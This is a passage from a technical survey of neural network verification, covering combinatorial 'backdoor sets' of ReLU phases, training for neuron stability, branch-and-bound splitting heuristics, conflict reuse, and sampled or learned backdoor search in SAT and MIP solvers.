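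As in SAT, this search puts the problem in XP when the parameter is the size $k$ of the set. When $k$ is the number of unstable neurons, deciding whether a backdoor set of at most $k$ neurons exists is as hard as verification itself, because by definition such a set exists exactly when the specification is true. This argument does not show that the problem is hard for small $k$.

No published theorem seems to settle whether finding a small set is fixed-parameter tractable. Xu and colleagues proved a result about how many binary variables an exact encoding needs, but it does not cover finding the smallest set in a given network.

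Fixing phases resembles unit propagation, and the closest result in logic is that detection for unit propagation is W[P]-complete. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that fixes some phases and then looks for other neurons that have become stable as a result, as $q$ did after we fixed $p$.

The similarity to unit propagation is only an analogy. To make it a theorem, one would have to construct networks in which fixing $k$ phases lets the relaxation prove the specification if and only if switching on $k$ gates switches on a whole circuit. This seems plausible because ReLU neurons can simulate AND and OR gates, but the proof would also have to rule out other sets of $k$ neurons that work by tightening the relaxation in some unintended way.

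Good sets might also be easier to find in practice with a relaxation than with unit propagation. Unit propagation reaches a contradiction, reaches a solution, or stops without either. A relaxation also gives a bound, and a set that does not yet prove the specification can still bring that bound closer to the required value. In the network with 1,000 copies, each useful split lowers the bound by 1, so a verifier can find a smallest set by repeatedly fixing any neuron that improves the bound. This can fail when neurons interact, because two splits may help only in combination.

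### Training networks with fewer unstable neurons

Instead of searching for a small set in a finished network, we can train the network so that few neurons are unstable in the first place. Xiao and his co-authors did this by adding a penalty for each neuron to the training objective:

$$-\tanh(1 + u \cdot l).$$

The penalty is low for a stable neuron, whose $u$ and $l$ have the same sign, and higher for an unstable one, whose $u$ and $l$ have a negative product. The penalty is smooth, so ordinary training methods can reduce it.

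The experiments started with a digit classifier trained to resist small changes to its input. An exact verifier given one hour per image could prove only 19% of the images robust. Pushing the weights towards zero and deleting the smallest ones raised this to 89%, even with the limit cut to two minutes, because the linear programs had fewer variables. The penalty on unstable neurons then made verification 4 to 13 times as fast and lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty cut the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times as fast, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point.

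The downside was greater on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For the largest changes tested, up to 8/255 per pixel value, the table compares networks trained with and without the penalty.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unchanged images | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Still correct under a strong attack | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Proved robust within two minutes | 7.09% | 20.27% |

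The network trained with the penalty did worse against the attack, so it was probably no more robust than the other network. The verifier found proofs for more images on this network mainly because it finished more often. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a good classifier for these photographs may need more unstable neurons than one for digits.

Later methods have made more neurons stable. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports a case in which more than half the neurons were stable, while networks trained by rival methods had almost none. Its networks were usually faster to verify, except in a comparison with a less robust network, for which the verifier quickly found counterexamples.

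In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026), Calvin Tsay of Imperial College London tested several penalties on small networks that stand in for a function that is hard to evaluate, so that an optimiser can search the network instead. The task is to find a network's smallest output over a box of inputs, which uses the same mixed-integer encoding as verification. One penalty targets the width $u - l$ of each neuron's bounds. Another targets the gap, at the training points, between the network's output and the value that the relaxation allows.

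The table gives results for networks with two inputs and 125 hidden neurons in five layers, trained to imitate a standard test function. The test errors are averages over three such functions, expressed as multiples of the error without a penalty. The penalties have a weight of 0.0001 unless the table lists a different one.

| Penalty | Unstable neurons | Cases searched | Solve time | Test error |
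|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | over 2.3 million | over 1,800 s | 1.00 |
| Bound width | 79 | 1,280 | 1.73 s | 0.78 |
| Bound width, 10 times the weight | 51 | 41 | 0.23 s | 1.75 |
| Relaxation gap | 125 | 693,029 | 582 s | 0.90 |
| Bound width and relaxation gap | 77 | 204 | 0.60 s | 0.89 |

A light penalty on bound width did not increase the error here, but a heavier one did. The penalty from 2018 had almost no effect. At least 122 neurons stayed unstable, and the solver still ran out of time. Tsay suggests that this penalty gives too weak a training signal. The hyperbolic tangent is nearly flat when $u \cdot l$ is far below −1, so the penalty barely pushes neurons with wide bounds towards stability.

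The experiments also show that a problem can be much easier than its number of unstable neurons suggests. For another test function and networks with 75 neurons, the solver had to search about 460,000 cases when there was no penalty. With both penalties, about 56 neurons were still unstable, but the solver finished in a tenth of a second without splitting any of them. The backdoor set therefore didn't need to include all the unstable neurons, because the empty set was enough for the solver's own relaxation. These networks have only two inputs, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

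The field's annual competition also uses networks trained this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons, some trained normally and others by two methods meant to make verification easier. The benchmark has a short time limit to reward fast proofs.

A network that is easy to verify may not be accurate. Liao and his co-authors describe a network with 107,496 ReLU neurons that was trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN takes two seconds per image on it and leaves none undecided, but the network classifies only 29% of its photographs correctly. The verifier leaves half the images undecided, after an average of 17 minutes each, on a digit classifier that has 500 neurons and 99% accuracy but had no such training. Liao and his co-authors also point out that retraining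 is often impossible, for example when the verifier's user has no access to the training data. The user then has to work with the existing unstable neurons and decide which ones to split.

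## How verifiers choose which neurons to split

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds a counterexample. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits one neuron at a time and chooses the next neuron separately in each resulting case, rather than looking for one set of neurons to fix throughout.

### Branch and bound step by step

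The verifier first restates the specification as a requirement that a single number, the margin, is positive for every allowed input. For local robustness, the margin is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label. Bunel and colleagues show that a few extra layers at the end of the network can compute the margin for a specification made of any combination of linear inequalities.

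The verifier then keeps a list of open cases. At first the list contains only the original problem, with no phases fixed. The verifier repeats these steps:

1. Take a case off the list. If the list is empty, the specification holds.
2. Use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, this case is finished.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the input at which the relaxation reached its lowest margin. If the network violates the specification there, stop and return that input as a counterexample.
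4. If it does not, pick an unstable neuron and add two cases to the list, one for each phase.

The search always ends if the relaxation is exact once every phase is fixed, as the linear program in the previous section is.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) traces these steps on a small network. The original problem has a lower bound of −2.1, but the suspicious input is a false alarm. Splitting one neuron gives two cases with bounds of −2 and −1.8, and both also produce false alarms. Splitting each of them gives four more cases. Two have a bound of 0.4 and are finished, one has a bound of −0.3 and produces another false alarm, and the last has a bound of −1.4 and contains a real counterexample. By then the verifier has computed seven bounds.

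Five would have been enough if it had split the case at −2 before the case at −1.8. Their tool, Oliva, therefore starts with the cases that look most likely to contain a counterexample, based on the bound and on how many phases are already fixed. On 690 problems, it was up to 25 times as fast as earlier tools for digit classifiers and up to 80 times as fast for classifiers of small colour photographs. The speedups came mainly on problems where a counterexample existed. Changing the order saves little time when the specification is true, because the verifier has to finish every case anyway. The number of cases in a proof depends on the relaxation and on the choice of neuron in step 4.

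In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) used a tighter relaxation that constrains groups of neurons jointly. It settled cases earlier, so they needed far fewer splits. They point out that single splits help less in larger networks, where many other neurons remain unstable. Each bound also takes longer to compute with a tighter relaxation, so a proof with fewer splits is not always faster. One of their selection rules therefore adjusts the expected benefit of a split for the computing time it requires.

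Step 4 can split the range of an input instead of a neuron's phase, which works well when there are few inputs. Bunel and colleagues tested this on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Splitting inputs settled 98.4% of the queries within an hour each, while Reluplex, an earlier verifier that split neurons, settled 79.3% in two hours. For images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs, they found that splitting neurons works better.

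### Search trees and backdoor sets

A finished proof is a backdoor tree with the relaxation as its sub-solver, and different branches can split different neurons. Suppose the verifier splits neuron $r$ first, then splits $a$ where $r$ is active and $b$ where $r$ is inactive. The tree has four leaves, whereas splitting all three neurons in every branch would give eight.

We can still get a backdoor set from such a tree by collecting every neuron it splits, as long as fixing extra phases never loosens the bound. A proof with $m$ splits therefore shows that the smallest backdoor set has at most $m$ neurons.

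It gives no lower bound, however, because a large tree may only mean that the selection rule missed a small set.

Ren and colleagues recorded the trees that α,β-CROWN built for 100 problems on each of five networks. The tree sizes they report appear to be average numbers of cases, including those that had to be split further. The table adds the approximate number of splits, which is half the tree size. It also gives the share of branches on which the bound never fell after a split.

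| Network | Tree size | Splits | Branches where the bound never fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 163 | 81 | 98.1% |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 neurons | 2,535 | 1,267 | 72.3% |
| Photographs, base | 896 | 448 | 97.4% |
| Photographs, deep | 366 | 183 | 98.3% |
| Photographs, wide | 877 | 438 | 98.8% |

A typical proof on the first network gives a backdoor set of at most about 81 of the 512 neurons, provided that extra splits do not loosen the bound. A set of 81 neurons would have about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ combinations of phases, but the tree has only 82 leaves. On the second network, there are more splits than neurons, so some neurons must be split on more than one branch, and the number of splits gives no useful limit on the size of the backdoor set.

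The last column shows that the proviso matters. α,β-CROWN searches for good relaxation settings separately in each case, and the bound it finds after a split can be worse than the one before. Most such drops were small and temporary, but because of them, a superset of a backdoor set may not be a backdoor set for this verifier.

### Scoring every neuron in one pass

Ideally, a verifier would compare how much each possible split improves the bound. Measuring this exactly takes two new bound computations per neuron. Bunel and colleagues instead estimate the improvement for all neurons at once, with a rule called BaBSR that many later verifiers adopted.

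The rule makes one backward pass through the network, from the output to the inputs. The pass gives each neuron a number $\nu$ that measures how strongly the bound depends on the neuron's output. If $\nu$ is positive, a larger output from this neuron means a smaller margin. For an unstable neuron with bounds $l < 0 < u$ and constant term $c$, the score is

$$\left|\, \min\bigl(\sigma \nu c,\; (\sigma - 1)\nu c\bigr) + h \max(0, \nu) \,\right|, \qquad \sigma = \frac{u}{u-l}, \quad h = \frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

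Here $h$ is the height of the relaxation's triangle at $z = 0$, which is the largest error the relaxation can make for this neuron. Fixing the neuron's phase removes this error. The worst case uses the top of the triangle only if $\nu$ is positive, so the error counts only then. The first term estimates how the contribution of the constant $c$ changes when the neuron is inactive or active, and takes the less favourable of the two. BaBSR splits the neuron with the highest score.

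In the example from the previous section, $p = \max(0, x)$, $q = \max(0, 2x)$ and the task is to prove that $2p - q \le 0.5$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The margin is $0.5 - 2p + q$, so $\nu$ is 2 for $p$ and −1 for $q$. Both constants are zero. The triangle for $p$ has height 0.5, so $p$ scores 1, while $q$ scores 0. BaBSR therefore splits $p$, and the lower bound on the margin rises from −0.5 to 0.5, an increase equal to $p$'s score.

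BaBSR scores a neuron by the error it causes directly and ignores most of the effect that fixing it has on other neurons. In the example, if the verifier recomputes its bounds after each split, fixing $q$ also determines the phase of $p$ and proves the specification just as well, but $q$ still scores 0.

The scores can also be too similar to distinguish the candidates. When all the scores are close to zero, Bunel and his co-authors recommend another rule, such as a random choice that favours densely connected layers.

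### Trying splits before choosing one

Strong branching is the slower alternative. It computes the bounds for both phases of every candidate neuron and keeps the best split. With 1,000 unstable neurons, choosing one split takes 2,000 bound computations.

In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained a second neural network to imitate these choices using little computation. It is a graph neural network, which attaches a list of numbers to each node of a graph and updates each list using those of neighbouring nodes. The graph represents the network being verified, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight. The updates run forwards through the layers and then backwards, much as a verifier passes bounds forwards and sensitivities backwards. A scoring function then ranks the unstable neurons.

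This roughly halved the number of branches and the verification time on several convolutional networks, compared with the best hand-made rule of the time. A model trained on small networks and easy specifications also worked on larger networks and harder specifications. This transfer matters because the training examples come from strong branching, which is too slow to run on large networks.

Filtered smart branching (FSB), from 2021, needs no training. It shortlists neurons by their BaBSR scores, tries both phases of each, and picks the neuron whose split improves the bound most. It is the standard rule in α,β-CROWN.

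*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends FSB by looking two splits ahead. For each neuron on the shortlist, the method fixes each phase in turn, splits a further neuron in each case and evaluates the four results. With 15 candidates, one decision can take about 90 bound computations. The method therefore uses lookahead only for the first few splits, where a bad choice wastes the most work because every later case repeats it.

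Their scoring favours splits that help in both phases. If fixing a neuron makes $a$ other neurons stable in one case and $b$ in the other, the score is

$$\frac{ab}{a + b + 1}.$$

A split that stabilises nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each scores about 2.3. Balance matters in a proof because the verifier must finish both cases. The version for α,β-CROWN combines improvements in the bounds in the same way.

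Lookahead can also settle the phases of other neurons without extra computation. If a neuron is active in both trial cases, it must be active in the original case too, so the verifier need not split it. Davis and his co-authors use this in Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors, but not in α,β-CROWN, whose bounds may loosen after a split.

The table compares FSB with lookahead in α,β-CROWN. The last two columns give the average time for proofs that needed branching.

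| Network | Queries | Time limit | Solved, FSB | Solved, lookahead | Proof time, FSB | Proof time, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 360 s | 112 | 112 | 23.3 s | 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 72 | 360 s | 59 | 60 | 69.5 s | 64.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 200 s | 83 | 83 | 19.1 s | 15.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 200 | 450 s | 93 | 93 | 19.8 s | 16.5 s |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 200 | 200 s | 141 | 141 | 14.8 s | 11.5 s |
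| TinyImageNet | 200 | 360 s | 129 | 130 | 26.1 s | 22.7 s |

Lookahead cut proof time by 8 to 22% but solved only two more problems out of 1,072, so it mostly speeds up searches that would have finished anyway. About a third of the solved problems needed no branching, because an attack found a counterexample or the first relaxation was enough.

The gains in Marabou were larger but less consistent. On 235 queries whose input regions are defined by patterns of active and inactive neurons, Marabou solved 30 within 30 minutes with BaBSR and 47 with lookahead added. Changing a depth parameter from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the 47 to 36. On four networks that classify digits, the change ranged from one fewer query solved to nine more, out of 500.

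### Learning a rule from earlier queries

Users often run many queries on the same network, so experience from earlier queries might improve later choices. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. At each step, the program receives every unstable neuron's bounds and its scores under existing rules, then chooses which neuron to split and which phase to explore first.

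The program receives its penalty once the verifier has finished all the cases below a split. The penalty is the number of splits made there divided by the largest number possible, which is $2^k - 1$ when $k$ neurons are unstable. With ten unstable neurons, finishing after 31 splits gives a penalty of $31/1023$, or about 0.03. Learning from scratch was too slow, so the program first imitated existing rules and then explored on its own. Training took about two hours.

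The method was tested in the verifier Marabou on the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of one hour per query. The polarity rule prefers to split neurons whose bounds lie evenly around zero, and pseudo-impact prefers those whose earlier splits made the most progress.

| Rule | Safety queries solved, of 170 | Average time | Robustness queries solved, of 2,970 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
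| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The learned rule was on average about 10% faster than the best hand-made rule on safety queries and 6% faster on robustness queries, counting each unsolved query as a full hour. On the safety queries they solved, the learned rule and Polarity both averaged just under four minutes, so the advantage comes from a few hard queries that the learned rule finished in time. The experiment does not test learning at the top of the tree because all four rules shared the same first three splits.

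Nobody seems to have proved that any of these rules finds a tree close to the smallest possible. The rules are greedy, and the evidence for them comes mainly from benchmark experiments.

### Reusing conflicts

Verifiers can also reuse facts about the network, such as conflicts, in later queries. A conflict is a set of phases that no counterexample can have together. In the two-neuron example, $p$ cannot be active while the sum inside $q$ is negative, so "p active, q inactive" is a conflict. The phases fixed on the way to any finished leaf of a search tree also form a conflict. A conflict with three phases rules out one eighth of all combinations.

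*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) stores these conflicts and reuses them when a later query is narrower, that is, when it allows a subset of the earlier inputs and forbids a subset of the earlier outputs. If no counterexample to the wider query has a certain combination of phases, no counterexample to the narrower one can have it either. The conflicts are stored as clauses over phase variables, so a SAT solver can apply unit propagation to them at each step to close the current case or fix further phases.

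If the verifier proves the wider query, the narrower one also holds and needs no search. Reuse helps when the wider query ended with a counterexample or timed out. This happens often in a search for the largest $\epsilon$ at which a classifier is robust around an image, because the search moves to a smaller $\epsilon$ after each counterexample.

In Marabou, reuse cut the average time for this task from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images settled from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The second test concerned a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Whenever the verifier ran out of time, it divided the input region in two and carried the conflicts over to both halves. Reuse cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds over 491 queries.

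For each image, the verifier recorded about 107 conflicts in the search for $\epsilon$, but used them to close a case or fix a phase only about eight times. Closing one case near the top of the tree can remove the need to check many cases below it, which may explain why so few uses saved so much time.

### Finding how many splits a branch needs

Ordinary branch and bound computes a new bound after every split. If a branch needs 13 splits, the first 12 bounds are too weak to verify it. BMINER, which Ren and colleagues published in July 2026, is designed to skip computing most of these weak bounds.

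It relies on the bound usually rising along a branch, which makes finding the first positive bound like searching a nearly sorted list. The simpler version tests the branch after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 splits, doubling until the bound is positive, and then repeatedly halves the remaining range. If the bound first becomes positive after 13 splits, the search next tests 12, 14 and 13, so it computes eight bounds instead of 13.

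The better version also uses the size of the bound. If the original problem has a bound of −2 and four splits have raised it to −1.5, the bound has risen by an average of 0.125 per split. At that rate it would reach zero after 16 splits, so BMINER tests the branch at 16 splits next and corrects the estimate if necessary. Once it has found the length of the branch, it adds the untested opposite phase of each split to the list of open cases.

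Because BMINER skips ahead, it must choose several neurons at once. It takes the $k$ neurons with the highest FSB scores, without recomputing the scores after each split. BMINER comes closer to choosing a set than the other methods in this section, although the set applies to only one part of the tree.

Ren and his co-authors compared the better version of BMINER with α,β-CROWN on the 500 problems used for the tree-size table. BMINER reduced the average time by 17 to 29%, depending on the network. The largest reduction was 44.7%, and in the worst case BMINER was 16.7% slower. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it solved 385 problems, compared with 371 for α,β-CROWN.

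They also report how many splits the branches needed in two sample problems:

| Splits on the branch | Branches, first problem | Branches, second problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 70 | 1,151 |
| 8 to 15 | 26 | 441 |
| 16 to 40 | 8 | 367 |

Most branches are short, but a minority are much longer. The whole proof for the first problem has 104 leaves, whereas a fixed set of only the 16 or more neurons from one of its long branches would have at least 65,536 combinations. Branch and bound gets much of its efficiency from splitting on this many neurons only where necessary. The figures do not rule out a smaller fixed set of other neurons, because the selection rule was not designed to find one.

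### What complete verifiers can handle now

The field compares its tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks that year. All the queries in a benchmark had to fit into six hours, which allows, for example, 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

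α,β-CROWN came first. NeuralSAT, which learns conflicts within a query as SAT solvers do, came second. PyRAT, in third place, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ones.

Results published in the past year suggest the current limits. On the 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks, Marabou settled 86% of the safety queries within an hour on a single processor. On the 1,024-neuron digit classifier, α,β-CROWN settled 53 of 100 problems within 1,000 seconds each. On the much larger CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, it settled 56% and 65% within six minutes.

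Davis and colleagues report that their networks for CIFAR and TinyImageNet have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, above the rough limit of ten million given in the 2025 survey of architectural backdoors. But size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Bunel and colleagues found that the same network can be easy or hard depending on $\epsilon$, and the experiments on stable neurons showed that training also matters.

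Most of these queries concern local robustness around a single image. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof about exact real-number arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, because floating-point results depend on rounding and the order of operations.

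## Random and learned search for small sets

The verifiers in the previous section choose each split as they reach it, but a solver could instead pick a small set of variables before it starts and branch on those first. No known method finds the smallest such set efficiently, so researchers guess sets, score the guesses and, more recently, train models to guess better. Most of the evidence comes from SAT and mixed-integer programming, but one experiment uses neural network verification problems.

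### Sampling

The simplest search draws a random set of $s$ variables and runs the sub-solver on each assignment to them. It rejects the set at the first assignment that the sub-solver cannot decide. After many draws, it keeps the smallest set that passed.

Suppose there are $n$ variables and a single smallest backdoor set of $k$ variables. A draw succeeds if it contains all $k$ of them, because adding variables to a backdoor set gives another backdoor set. There are $\binom{n}{s}$ possible draws. In a successful one, the other $s-k$ variables can be any of the remaining $n-k$, so the chance of success is

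$$\frac{\binom{n-k}{s-k}}{\binom{n}{s}} = \frac{s(s-1)\cdots(s-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)} \le \left(\frac{s}{n}\right)^k.$$

If a problem has 1,000 variables and a single backdoor set of 5, a random draw of 20 variables contains that set about once in 530 million tries. Confirming a successful draw takes about a million calls to the sub-solver, one for each assignment. Draws of 100 variables succeed about once in 110,000 tries, but each has $2^{100}$ assignments, too many to check. Random sampling is therefore practical only if the problem has many backdoor sets. Otherwise, the search needs some hint about which variables to try.

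### Backdoor sets in mixed-integer programs

Linear programming can supply such a hint. *Backdoors to Combinatorial Optimization* (Dilkina, Gomes and colleagues, 2009) extended backdoor sets to mixed-integer programs. Here a strong backdoor set is a small set of integer variables for which branch and bound, branching on these variables alone, either finds an optimal solution and proves it optimal or proves that no solution exists. The sub-solver solves the linear program that remains when the other integer variables may take fractional values.

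The 2009 experiments sampled sets both uniformly and with a bias towards variables whose values in the first linear program were close to halfway between two whole numbers. Biased sampling worked much better. *Finding Backdoors to Integer Programs* (Khalil, Vaezipoor and Dilkina, 2021) reports that these experiments found sets of 10 to 20 variables for some standard test problems with many hundreds to thousands of integer variables. Such sets have between about a thousand and a million assignments, which is few enough to check.

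Branching order can matter in optimisation. A solver closes a case when its bound is no better than the best solution found so far, so finding a good solution early lets it close more cases later. In verification, the target is fixed from the start because the margin only has to stay above zero. So if the relaxation never loosens after a split, the order affects the number of cases but not whether the set is sufficient. Dilkina and colleagues also found that proving a solution optimal sometimes takes a smaller set than finding it. This is mildly encouraging for safety proofs, which need a bound rather than an optimal solution.

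In 2011, Fischetti and Monaci took another approach, for programs whose integer variables are all 0 or 1. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner of its feasible region. Suppose that at every corner where some 0–1 variable is fractional, at least one variable in the chosen set is fractional. Fixing the variables in the set at 0 or 1 then excludes all those corners, so each remaining linear program either has an optimum where every 0–1 variable is 0 or 1, or has no solution. Finding such a set is again a hitting set problem. There are usually too many corners to list, so their method collects them in batches. Khalil and colleagues tried it on 142 problems, and it failed to return a set of eight variables for half of them.

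### Scoring sets that almost work

A search that learns only whether each set passes or fails gets no guidance until it succeeds. Khalil and his co-authors therefore give partial credit. They let the solver branch only on the candidate set and look at which cases it closes. A case at depth $d$ has fixed $d$ binary variables and covers a fraction $2^{-d}$ of all assignments. The score, called the tree weight, is the sum

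$$\sum_{\text{closed cases}} 2^{-d}.$$

If the solver closes one case at depth 1 and another at depth 3, the score is $0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625$. A strong backdoor set scores 1.

They use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to choose variables one at a time until the list is full. At each step, the program favours variables that led to high scores earlier, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It then fills the rest of the list at random, runs the solver and credits the score to every choice that led there. To keep the search manageable, it considers only variables that are fractional in the solution to the first linear program.

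With five hours on ten processor cores per problem, this usually found higher-scoring sets of eight variables than biased sampling did, though few of those sets were likely to be true backdoor sets. In one-hour trials, the best settings gave an average score of 0.35, so a typical set settled only about a third of the assignments.

These sets still helped the commercial solver CPLEX, which branched on them first and then continued as usual. On the 45 to 47 problems that it solved within an hour both with and without the sets, average time fell by 2 to 12%, depending on the random seed. Those problems took about three minutes on average, so five hours of searching took longer than the time it could save on any one of them.

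### Predicting sets with a trained model

The time spent searching matters less if experience with some problems helps to predict good sets for similar ones. In *Learning Pseudo-Backdoors for Mixed Integer Programs*, Ferber, Song and colleagues (2021) predict pseudo-backdoors, which are sets of variables that make the solver faster when it branches on them first. This is a weaker goal than finding a set that is enough to solve the problem.

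The method samples 50 candidate sets, each with 1% of the integer variables, again favouring fractional ones. A graph neural network ranks the candidates. It is trained on pairs of sets to predict which one leads to the shorter solving time, so it doesn't need to predict the time itself. A second network then determines whether the solver uses the top-ranked set or its default settings.

The tests used a problem about choosing nodes in a graph for their rewards, with a penalty for removing edges between them. The second network was essential, because always using the top-ranked set raised Gurobi's average time on the easier problems from 611 to 960 seconds. With the second network, which ruled out using the set on 70 of 100 problems, the average was 601 seconds. On the harder problems, the full method cut the average time by 8%.

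Cai, Huang and Dilkina (2024) dropped the random candidates in *Learning Backdoors for Mixed Integer Linear Programs with Contrastive Learning*. For each training problem, they ran the Monte Carlo search, timed the 50 best sets it found, and kept up to five that beat Gurobi's default by the most and up to five that were slowest. Their network gives every variable a score, and a set's score is the sum of its variables' scores. Contrastive learning raises the scores of the fast sets relative to those of the slow ones. For a new problem, the method takes the variables with the highest scores.

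In *Multi-task Representation Learning for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Cai, Huang and Dilkina (2024) trained one network to predict both sets of variables to branch on and good solutions. The shared training helped most on problems larger than those in the training data. On those problems, the network cut Gurobi's average time by about 15%, compared with 9% for a network trained only to predict sets.

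The table gives average times over 100 test problems in each row.

| Method | Test problems | Gurobi alone | With predicted set | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and second network | Independent sets, harder | 2,533 s | 2,326 s | 8% |
| Contrastive | Independent sets | 633 s | 533 s | 16% |
| Contrastive | Set cover | 171 s | 149 s | 13% |
| Contrastive | Facility location | 46.7 s | 39.6 s | 15% |
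| Contrastive | Neural network verification | 9.24 s | 7.81 s | 15% |
| Multi-task | Auctions, large | 831 s | 740 s | 11% |
| Multi-task | Independent sets, large | 489 s | 401 s | 18% |
| Multi-task | Vertex cover, large | 462 s | 394 s | 15% |

The verification problems each concern one image and a convolutional network that classifies digits, and they have 167 binary variables on average. The predicted sets made Gurobi faster on 80 of the problems and slower on 20. This is direct evidence that a model can learn which of a network's binary variables to branch on first, but the problems are small. Gurobi is also a general solver, and a specialised verifier such as α,β-CROWN might gain less.

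Training also takes a lot of computing time. Collecting sets took five hours with ten parallel workers for each of 200 training problems, or 10,000 worker-hours in total. At 1.43 seconds saved per query, recovering that time would take about 25 million queries.

On these verification problems, more than half of the sets that the Monte Carlo search selected beat Gurobi's default. Many different sets therefore seem to help.

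### Sets that work for most assignments

Another way to make the search easier is to let the sub-solver fail on some assignments. In *On Probabilistic Generalization of Backdoors in Boolean Satisfiability*, Semenov, Pavlenko and colleagues define a $\rho$-backdoor as a set of variables for which the sub-solver decides at least a fraction $\rho$ of all assignments. With $\rho = 1$, this is an ordinary strong backdoor set. They use unit propagation as the sub-solver and send the undecided cases to a complete SAT solver.

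Random sampling can estimate the fraction. To test whether it is at least $1 - \varepsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of wrongly concluding that it is, they draw

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{16 \ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

random assignments and require the sub-solver to decide at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon/2$ of them. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that takes about 480,000 samples, however large the set is. But the number of leftover cases still grows with the set. With 40 variables, 1% of the assignments is about 11 billion cases.

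Semenov and his co-authors therefore look for sets that are small as well as nearly complete. They use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the better sets in a small population of candidates. One of their formulas, with 1,213 variables, states that two sorting algorithms give different results on some list of four 7-bit numbers. Proving it unsatisfiable shows that the algorithms agree on every such list. The search found a set of 12 variables with $\rho = 0.996$, so unit propagation decides all but about 16 of the set's 4,096 assignments. The SAT solver Glucose 3 took about 420 seconds to solve every case, compared with 936 seconds for the original formula.

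Those times exclude the search for the set, which took between half an hour and six hours per formula on 16 threads. In *Probabilistic Generalization of Backdoor Trees with Application to SAT*, Semenov, Chivilikhin and colleagues reduced the search time to seconds, with similar solving times. They search for backdoor trees instead of sets, so testing a candidate takes fewer calls.

The leftover cases can still be hard, but combining several sets makes them easier. Suppose the sub-solver refutes all but 16 undecided cases for each of two sets of 12 variables. Any satisfying assignment must then agree with one leftover case from each set. There are at most 256 such combinations, and each fixes up to 24 variables instead of 12. For the sorting formula, five sets left about a million combinations. The solver MiniSat finished them all in 6% of the time it needed for the original formula, again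 not counting the search for the sets.

Semenov (2022), in *Backdoors in combinatorial problems and their probabilistic generalizations*, also reports speedups from probabilistic backdoors on 0–1 integer programs. These programs are closer to the encoding of a ReLU network, although that encoding also needs continuous variables.

Chivilikhin, Pavlenko and Semenov (2023), in *Decomposing Hard SAT Instances with Metaheuristic Optimization*, go further and use a complete solver on every case. They look for the set $B$ with the lowest estimated total solving time, which is $2^{|B|}$ times the average time per case in a random sample. If 1,000 sampled cases of a 12-variable set take 0.01 seconds each on average, the estimate is about 41 seconds. The estimate can be far too low if the sample misses rare cases that take enormously longer than the rest.

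### Faster solving and proof

A predicted set only determines which variables the solver branches on first. The solver still has to complete its own search, and it branches on other variables when the set is not enough. A bad prediction therefore slows the search but cannot make the answer wrong. Even a good prediction proves nothing by itself, so the 15% saving on the digit classifier does not show that the predicted variables alone would settle any of those problems.

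A set gives a proof once every one of its cases has a proof, whether the set came from a theorem, a trained model or a lucky guess. Proving only a sample of the cases is not enough. Suppose a verifier samples 480,000 combinations of phases for 30 neurons and proves the specification in all of them. By the test above, we could be fairly confident that the relaxation succeeds on at least 99% of the combinations. But it could still fail on more than ten million others, and any of those could contain a counterexample.

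Chivilikhin and colleagues show how to turn a set found by sampling into a complete proof. They solve every case and keep a separate proof for each hard one, so that several computers can check the proofs in parallel. For sets of fewer than 15 variables, typically at most 1,000 cases are hard. Unit propagation refutes the others, which they combine into far fewer formulas.

The same procedure should also work for ReLU networks, with phases in place of Boolean variables and a relaxation in place of unit propagation. A verifier could search for the set by sampling, check all its cases and split further wherever the relaxation fails. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a trained network.

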